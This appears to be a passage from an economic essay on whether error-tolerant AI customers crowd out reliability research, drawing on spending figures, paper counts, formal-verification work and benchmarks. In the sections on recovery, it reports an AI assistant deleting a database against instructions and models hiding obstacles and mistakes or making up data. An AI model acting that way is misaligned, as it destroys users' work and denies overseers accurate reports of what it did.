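If customers and tests give developers too little reason to work on reliability, the effect should show in their research spending. According to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on ongoing research. That was about 60% of Anthropic's revenue. But no developer appears to publish how much of its research budget goes to reliability.

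### Who pays for the research

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for Anthropic are approximate because they come from press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

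| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for research | Computing to serve customers | Staff and other costs | Research computing as a share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 42% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 59% |

After paying for the computing power that served its customers, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left, less than half of what it spent on computing for research. At MiniMax and Z.ai, the remaining revenue would have covered only about a tenth of that spending. Investors paid for most of the research at all three companies, presumably because of the customers they expected later. The customer mix investors expected may therefore have influenced research more than the actual one.

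OpenAI also depended on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

Anthropic's revenue now covers much more of its costs. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, about 55% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). (This overlaps with the $9.74 billion for research, since much of that research consists of running computers.) Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year,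 after using a net $2 billion a year earlier. The company has also kept $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, according to Mowshowitz. A lack of money would therefore not have delayed a reliability project that Anthropic expected to be profitable.

Reliability research could be delayed or cut back even at a company with plenty of cash if bidding for chips pushes up the price of computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Its profit margin fell, and according to Sacra, the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend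 $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

### Why reliability is hard to find in the accounts

The published estimates divide research spending by stage, not by purpose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train, a method that can't distinguish experiments on hallucination from experiments on other problems.

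Even OpenAI's own accountants might not be able to separate spending on reliability from spending on capability. If a developer trains a model on programming problems and rewards it whenever its code passes the tests, the model learns to solve harder problems and also makes fewer mistakes on easy ones, so the accountants could count the training run as spending on either. If the developer then adds a small reward for admitting that a problem is too hard, as the researchers who trained Qwen3-8B did for factual questions, the model may hallucinate much less at almost no extra cost. A huge set of medical tests, however, could cost millions without changing the model at all. Even an accurate figure for reliability spending would therefore be a poor measure of progress.

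Some spending on reliability falls outside research budgets. If a model answers every question twice and compares the answers, the second answer is a cost of serving customers. If a company trains a model further to adapt it for hospitals, the cost appears in that company's accounts, not the developer's. The same would be true if the travel agencies in Tsoy's example trained a model further, as they could.

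Developers also have a commercial reason to blur the distinction between reliability research and other safety research. When Anthropic announced a funding round in 2025, it credited its research on alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (finding out how they work inside) with supporting its models' performance and reliability. Someone who accepted that description could count the whole alignment budget as spending on reliability, while someone interested only in false statements to users might count very little of it.

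The closest thing to a published figure on reliability spending is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate of the extra computation needed to monitor its models. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI put this at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, varying widely by kind of work. OpenAI gave the estimate when it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The monitoring is for safety, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on reducing hallucination. But it bears on Xing's argument that developers will avoid the recurring cost of estimating uncertainty, because a developer will evidently accept a recurring cost of this size if it fears the consequences of an error enough.

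### What developers publish

Research papers are easier to count than research spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, based on their titles and abstracts.

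Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts for keywords about particular risks and uses. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI if two of its four authors work there. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers, which total 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities after this adjustment.

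| Subject | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in actual use, including hallucination. The companies did publish few papers on accuracy, only 24 in five years, which is less than one per company per year. But accuracy made up twice as large a share of their papers as of the universities' papers, so commercial pressure doesn't seem to have pushed the subject aside and may even have helped it.

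Medicine is different. Its share of papers at the companies is less than half its share at the universities. Gans's economic model would predict roughly this if most customers tolerate errors, since everyone gains something from a lower average error rate but few customers need an AI that is safe to use in a hospital. A simpler explanation is that universities employ many medical researchers, who would write more papers about hospitals whatever AI companies' customers wanted. Also, only 26% of the medical papers from the two groups together, or about 16 papers, count as research on safety and reliability.

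The keywords also miss a lot. Those for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on drug doses that used none of these words would not count. Those for accuracy include "hallucinations" and "factual error" but not "calibration" or "uncertainty", although high-stakes users in Gans's model need calibration most. There is no category for law.

Published papers may be a poor guide to what companies work on. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company would have an obvious reason to hold back a method that cuts hallucination, because rivals could copy it. Fewer papers on reliability could therefore mean that the work had become more valuable. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose errors their products make in use.

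Other gaps come from the way Strauss and colleagues built the collection. They left out system cards, which report developers' tests of new models and contain much of what companies disclose about error rates. They also note that their data seem to lack an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, whose 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Citations matter to their argument that companies dominate the field, but one missing paper hardly affects the number of papers on each subject.

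The dates are a bigger problem for the question of crowding out. The count ends in March 2025, before OpenAI published its analysis of why models hallucinate and before Anthropic earned most of its revenue to date. It therefore mostly covers work that developers published before they had today's customers.

### Public and philanthropic money

Governments and charities can fund guarantees that customers won't pay for. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded research on proving that software is correct. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute mainly test models. Testing can reveal failures but rarely establishes a limit on how frequent or severe they could be.

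Public programmes are likely to be tiny compared with the developers' budgets. At its rate of research spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend $100 million in less than two days. But spending on proofs doesn't compete directly with spending on training, because much of the work on proofs needs specialists more than chips.

The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends that philanthropists fund a fellowship to quickly train many more experts in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for showing that a system does what its specification says. It measures success partly by how many critical systems each expert can secure. Its targets include software whose makers have too little incentive to secure it, such as programs used by small banks and hospitals. These users have a lot at stake but may be too few or too poor to make the work profitable.

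Commercial demand for the same specialists is growing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that the number of start-ups in the field has "skyrocketed". This could make hiring harder for public programmes, at least until more people enter the field or AI takes over most of the proof-writing.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI already does some of the work on reliability. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone.

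The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs to try. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million per second would need almost 40 billion years to get through them.

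A proof can cover all the inputs at once. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned the existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements, and Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines success as the program exiting normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. When a proof failed because the code had a bug, Claude could propose a repair. It found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write outside the memory set aside for them.

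The proofs run to about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Nobody needs to read them all, because a program called Rocq checks every step. If Claude invents a step that doesn't follow, Rocq rejects it and Claude can try again. In the formula for expected loss, *p* can be high because *u* is close to zero and *v* is only computing time. Writing proofs is therefore an error-tolerant use of AI, even though a high-stakes user could rely on the resulting guarantee.

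That guarantee applies only to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, and only to code compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a mathematical model of a Linux system. It also covers only the property that was proved. A library that decodes medical scans could satisfy it and still swap left and right in every image, because swapping them doesn't cause a crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. (They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with this.) In one case the project did prove more, showing that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format follows the published standard. That was possible because the standard already defined the correct output exactly.

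Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no recorded right answer. The proofs concern software, and the model that wrote them can still give a patient the wrong dose. A hospital could put verified software around the model, such as a program that blocks any dose above a limit for the patient's weight. A proof could then guarantee that no larger dose got through if the recorded weight was correct, but not that a dose below the limit was the one the patient needed.

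It is hard to tell how far the proofs are a spillover from coding revenue. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes engineers' new interest in verification mainly to AI coding. Agents write programs that nobody fully understands, so people need another way to trust those programs, and the same agents make proofs faster to write. Gavran also expects the remaining gains to come from making sure code is correct once writing it takes almost no time. The programmer in the earlier example, who spent $10 reviewing each piece of code, would be an obvious customer for verification. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, has used Claude to express Anthropic's own code in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

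Coding customers have probably paid for much of the skill Claude needed to write the proofs, since they are a large source of Anthropic's revenue and writing proofs is much like writing programs. Anthropic, however, says it took on the project because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice. A developer worried about cyberattacks might have paid for these proofs even without coding customers, although its model would have been worse at writing them.

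### Looking for crowding out

A fall in reliability's share of the budget would not be enough to show crowding out, because spending on reliability could still have risen. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.808 billion in the same months of 2026. If 8% of it had gone to reliability in 2025 and 4% in 2026, the amount would have more than doubled, from $350 million to $752 million. Some of that increase would only have paid for higher prices.

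Error-tolerant uses could be crowding out reliability research even if the amount of that research were growing. Whether they are depends on what the developer would have spent on it with different customers, and there is no record of that. A company that sold only to hospitals might have put half of its research budget into reliability, but that budget might also have been much smaller, because investors would have expected less from the company.

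Besides consumer products, the race between AI developers also competes with reliability for researchers and chips. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that sold only to hospitals would face the same race, so if Anthropic turned out to spend very little on reliability, the race might explain it better than the customer mix. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI, which could justify more work on reliability than customers would pay for. Mowshowitz thinks the company is more willing to make real sacrifices for safety than the prospectus suggests.

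Comparing developers would give only weak evidence of whether error-tolerant uses affect spending on reliability. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and OpenAI has far more consumers, but they also differ in their founders, finances and research interests. A new law that made hospitals liable for AI errors would change the market independently of developers' decisions, as the ageing population did in Acemoglu and Linn's drug study, but researchers would need to see how developers' spending changed afterwards.

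A sudden shortage of computing power would be a more direct test, because it forces a developer to choose between projects. Anthropic may have faced such a shortage in the third quarter of 2026, when it had to buy expensive short-term capacity. If internal records showed that it cut computing time for reliability projects more than for equally promising consumer features, that would be better evidence of crowding out than any annual total.

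## Measured reliability over time

Developers don't publish what they spend on reliability, but outsiders can measure how reliable their models are. If revenue from error-tolerant uses had led developers to neglect reliability, models should have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. That pattern wouldn't prove neglect, because reliability may be harder to improve than capability, but steady gains in reliability would be evidence against it.

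### Knowing more or guessing less

AA-Omniscience, the factual test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is useful here because developers can't raise their scores by making models guess more. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the best model scored only slightly above zero, so it gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score was 33 in an edition from about spring 2026 and 44 in one from about September. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder edition, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

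A model can improve its score by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The published figures for three models are enough to separate these two effects.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all that were not right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
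| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 12% of questions wrongly, half the rate of Claude Fable 5.1. If it had guessed as readily as Fable 5.1 on the questions it couldn't get right, the rate would have been about 15%. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly, and the rest came from guessing less.

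Google's models, by contrast, reduced their wrong answers mostly by guessing less. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of questions right and, given the 88% hallucination rate VentureBeat reported, about 39% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its overall score can't be above 64, since versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, so it gets at most about 66% right. Guessing less therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the fall in wrong answers, though the harder questions exaggerate this share somewhat.

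The two routes have different implications for incentives. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4, which had the highest accuracy at the launch, may have owed its lead to its size and the computing power used in pretraining. A bigger model knows more about medicine and law as well as programming, so high-stakes users benefit no matter who pays for the training. How readily a model guesses depends more on what its developer chooses to reward. Google cut its models' wrong answers from 39% to a few per cent in about a year. If Google already knew how to do this when it released Gemini 3 Pro, that would be evidence of dilution, but it may have learned how only later.

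Cheaper models seem to benefit too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained these two lower-priced models with methods similar to those for GPT-6 Astra, and lists factuality among the advances that carried over. A seller following Mussa and Rosen's logic would have held back some of that improvement to protect sales of the expensive model.

Progress has not been smooth. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall on Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5.2, at its release in November 2026, but developers who tried it complained of instability and more hallucination, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. These first-day impressions are much weaker evidence than a test.

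Web search appears to make up for much of what a model doesn't know. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for late-2025 models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73% on a set it could research online, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 84%. The two sets contain different questions, however, and the scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The same models scored only 62–70% on grounding (keeping to the contents of a document they have been given), which is closer to what a lawyer or doctor would ask of them.

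### Succeeding every time

A model that answers most questions correctly may still fail on a task it has completed before. Rabanser and colleagues tested for this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

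If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

**C = (2p − 1)²**

This measure of consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The chance of at least one success matters to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works, but a customer whose refund depends on a single attempt needs the agent to succeed every time.

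Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. The components of the reliability score changed very differently.

| What Rabanser and colleagues measured | Result in recent models |
| --- | --- |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Still low, with little improvement |
| Coping with faulty tools | Close to the maximum for most models |
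| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Generally better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Keeping to rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Much better |

Calibration is one of the things that improved most, although, based on the economic models, revenue from error-tolerant uses seemed likely to do little for it. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for it deliberately. The improvement is less useful to a hospital than it sounds, because on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at stating higher confidence in their successes than in their failures. That difference in confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

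The low consistency scores may partly reflect progress. If an agent goes from always failing at a task to succeeding half the time, and then to always succeeding, its consistency goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Models halfway through learning many new tasks will therefore look inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models may have failed every time. The τ-bench results also depend on only 26 tasks, because nearly half of the original 50 contained errors.

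### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

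A longer horizon is partly a gain in reliability. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, a one-hour horizon implies a 50% chance of such a mistake per hour, and a 27-hour horizon implies about 2.5%. By this measure, the best models' hourly failure rate fell to a twentieth of its former level in 20 months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have neglected reliability in software.

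Most buyers, though, want a success rate above 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5's time horizon, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, so it must have failed at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

METR instead assumes a curve of the form

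**odds of success = (h / t)^β**

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give a *β* of about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon about half as long again, but an 80% horizon only a quarter longer. That is the pattern we would expect if reliability lagged capability, but two models are too few to establish it.

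The assumed curve may also be wrong for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that curve. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a slight improvement in the model could lengthen it a lot. The estimate of a 30-second horizon at 99% is even less certain.

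The longest horizons are also uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long a person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The pace of improvement is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

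Results from real work are less impressive than results from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as the lengths in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At a ratio of 33, a model that could handle eight-hour tasks on a benchmark would handle only tasks of about 15 minutes at OpenAI. The ratio exaggerates unreliability if real tasks are also harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, for example because the instructions are vague, but buyers have to deal with vague instructions too.

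### Compounding errors and recovery

Small error rates compound over long tasks, as in the earlier 50-step example. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success and the agent cannot repair mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, it would need about 99.9% success per step over 100 steps, and about 99.99% over 1,000 steps.

Suppose each step costs 10 cents, and a set of tests at the end shows whether the job succeeded. A customer who reruns failed jobs until they pass would pay:

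| Success per step | Cost per successful one-step job | Chance of completing 100 steps | Cost per successful 100-step job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | $0.101 | 37% | $27.32 |
| 99.5% | $0.1005 | 61% | $16.51 |
| 99.9% | $0.1001 | 90% | $11.05 |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts costs by 60% for a customer with long jobs, but by less than 1% for a customer with single-step jobs. Long coding tasks therefore create commercial demand for very low error rates, even though the customer can easily catch each error. A developer that bills by the token would collect less for each finished job, but it could charge more per token or take customers from less reliable rivals.

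In practice, many errors don't make the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this kind of recovery because faulty code often fails a test or produces an error message. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and most models did almost as well as they had without the faults.

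Developers can therefore satisfy many coding customers by improving recovery, without making their models get more steps right the first time. Those customers also have limited reason to pay for consistency. If an agent succeeds on a random 80% of attempts and tests identify the successes, rerunning it a few times works nearly as well as using a perfect agent. A hospital can't do this if it has no quick way to test a diagnosis. The agents measured coped well with faulty tools but remained inconsistent, which fits this account, although the faults may just have been easy to handle.

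Recovery is no help when an agent does something irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. A person also can't step in if the agent doesn't tell them something went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". An agent that summarises nine of a patient's ten test results without mentioning that it couldn't open the tenth produces a report that looks complete. In the formula for expected loss, such omissions raise *u*, the chance that an error goes uncaught, even if *p* has fallen.

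OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer. A company that builds a medical product on the same model may have to write and test its own instructions. The problem extends beyond one release. Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

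### Do the gains reach medicine, law and elections?

If spillover happened, error rates must have fallen in fields whose customers didn't pay for the improvement. AA-Omniscience offers some evidence that they have. Software is only one of its six fields, which also include health and law. Even if a third of the questions were about software and the score on those had risen from 0 to 100, software would account for only half of the top score's rise to 67. But a model can have a high average and still do poorly in one field. In the spring 2026 edition, models from three developers led in the six fields, and Artificial Analysis advised choosing a model based on its intended use.

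Recalling medical facts is also different from practising medicine. The ward-round study described earlier tested one model at one point in time, so it can't show whether dangerous errors are becoming rarer. Researchers need to run successive models on the same cases to find that out, as they can with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI grades against criteria written by physicians.

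Artificial Analysis tests models on legal work using 120 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, across 24 practice areas. Under the current rules, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, so small error rates matter as much as they do in long coding tasks. If each document makes 50 factual claims and the model independently invents 1% of them, about 39% of documents will contain at least one invention. A model could become much better at legal reasoning and still fail on all of those documents. Lawyers also can't run a test suite on a contract, so they have to find inventions by reading it.

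Elections are a useful test of spillover because voters asking about polling places bring in little revenue and may not notice a wrong answer until it is too late to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

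Anthropic's best model leads the factual recall test, yet Claude did worse than Copilot or ChatGPT on the nonprofit's voting questions. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Factual recall is not enough for voting questions because deadlines and polling places change and vary by location, so a model has to look up the current rules or send the voter to someone who knows them. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers. If the improvement holds up, lack of attention to the problem may have been a bigger obstacle than lack of know-how.

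### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They cite their own experiments, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, so the two sources are not fully independent.

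METR's latest tests, which it ran separately, give them some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests why progress might differ between the two kinds of task. The three measures on which it found faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and the training rewards those that work. A computer can easily check a program or a calculation millions of times, but checking medical advice takes a doctor's time, and the right answer may not be known for years. Epoch AI cautions that progress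 may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

There is also evidence for the opposing view, that general progress improves reliability everywhere. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, and factual recall, calibration and rule-following have all improved outside programming. Progress in coding can spread to other fields even as the gap between them grows. If the error rate in coding falls from 10% to 1% while the rate in medical advice falls from 10% to 5%, patients are better off, even though medicine has fallen behind coding. Such a gap would matter more to a hospital that wants to let AI work unattended than to one whose doctors check everything it produces.

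### Better scores without guarantees

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that models have improved on benchmarks without becoming safe to use unsupervised where a failure could injure someone. Carchidi says that a model for such uses must be accurate and must always produce the same output for the same input.

The second requirement, consistency, is stricter than necessary. A model whose wording varies could still have a proven limit on how often it errs, and the statistical method that Kotte describes doesn't require identical outputs. Consistency also doesn't make a model correct, since it could give every child the same wrong dose. But it makes testing more informative, because a result obtained today is more likely to hold tomorrow.

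Carchidi's more general point is harder to answer. Engineers have no established theory of how a deep neural network will behave on inputs unlike its training data, so they can't predict that behavior from a test score. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals, and some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Stopping is much safer than driving on blindly, but the cars' good record on ordinary days had not shown that they could cope with a power cut.

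Carchidi also draws on an argument by Mary Cummings, who studies autonomous systems. Military drones went through about 30 years of research and development, while generative AI went almost straight from the laboratory to mass use. It largely skipped the middle stage, in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions to learn how it fails. On this account, error-tolerant customers did affect reliability, because they gave companies a market for products that had not been through that stage. Customers then had to reorganise their work around the faults. They also exposed the models to conditions that laboratory researchers would not have thought to test, but developers learn from this only if someone notices the failures and reports them.

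Carchidi recommends that the US government invest $1.5 billion over five years in systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. This recommendation assumes that the obstacle is largely technical and that more of the same kind of training won't remove it.

### Difficulty or incentive?

If good judgement in medicine is hard to train for, reliability there would lag even if every customer were a hospital. Comparing developers with different customers can help separate this difficulty from the effect of incentives. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI and Google have huge numbers of consumers, yet Rabanser and colleagues found similar overall reliability across all three, which they describe as an industry-wide plateau. If the customer mix mattered a great deal, we would expect Anthropic's models to stand out. They were better calibrated than the others, but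 not more reliable overall. But the comparison is weak because the three companies watch the same leaderboards and all sell coding tools.

There is demand for reliable AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Businesses that automate customer service have reason to want the same request to get the same result each time, and coding agents still fail in ways that cost their users money. Consistency has improved very little despite this demand, which suggests that it is hard to achieve.

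Incentives are a better explanation where a method exists and developers don't use it. Readiness to guess is the clearest case, since Google changed it so much between two generations of models. Some of the inconsistency may be another case. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, and the results still varied. One cause is that companies process many customers' requests together to save money, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic that produces each answer. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the servers are busy. A hospital could avoid this by paying for a system that always does the arithmetic the same way, though a reworded question could still get a different answer.

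## Markets where errors are expensive

Hospitals, law firms and robotaxi passengers can all lose a great deal from an AI error. Hospitals and law firms usually have a professional check the AI's output, so a company can sell them an unreliable model as long as the doctors and lawyers catch its mistakes. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so a company can't sell rides until its cars drive safely without help.

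### Medicine and law

If nobody catches an error in a dose an AI tool suggests or in patient notes it drafts, the patient suffers and the doctor or hospital may have to pay compensation. So hospitals have doctors check the output. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes this sort of oversight as a "tax" on AI in its September 2025 article *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, and expects AI diagnoses to need a professional's approval for as long as models hallucinate.

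The cost of checking affects what a hospital will pay for reliability. Suppose a doctor whose time costs $180 an hour spends two minutes checking each of 4,000 AI-drafted notes a year, at a total cost of $24,000. A new model that makes half as many errors prevents some harm, but it saves none of that money unless the doctor can safely stop checking. The hospital might therefore pay only slightly more for each of many improvements, and then up to $24,000 a year more per doctor for the one that makes checking unnecessary.

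In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for $4 each. Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI worked without them. If they found no mistakes in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. But if a harmful renewal costs $20,000, as in the earlier drug-dose example, a $4 fee covers the average harm only when fewer than one renewal in 5,000 is harmful. Confirming that would take about 15,000 renewals without a harmful error. Renewals are still a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug, so most mistakes will probably do much less than $20,000 of harm.

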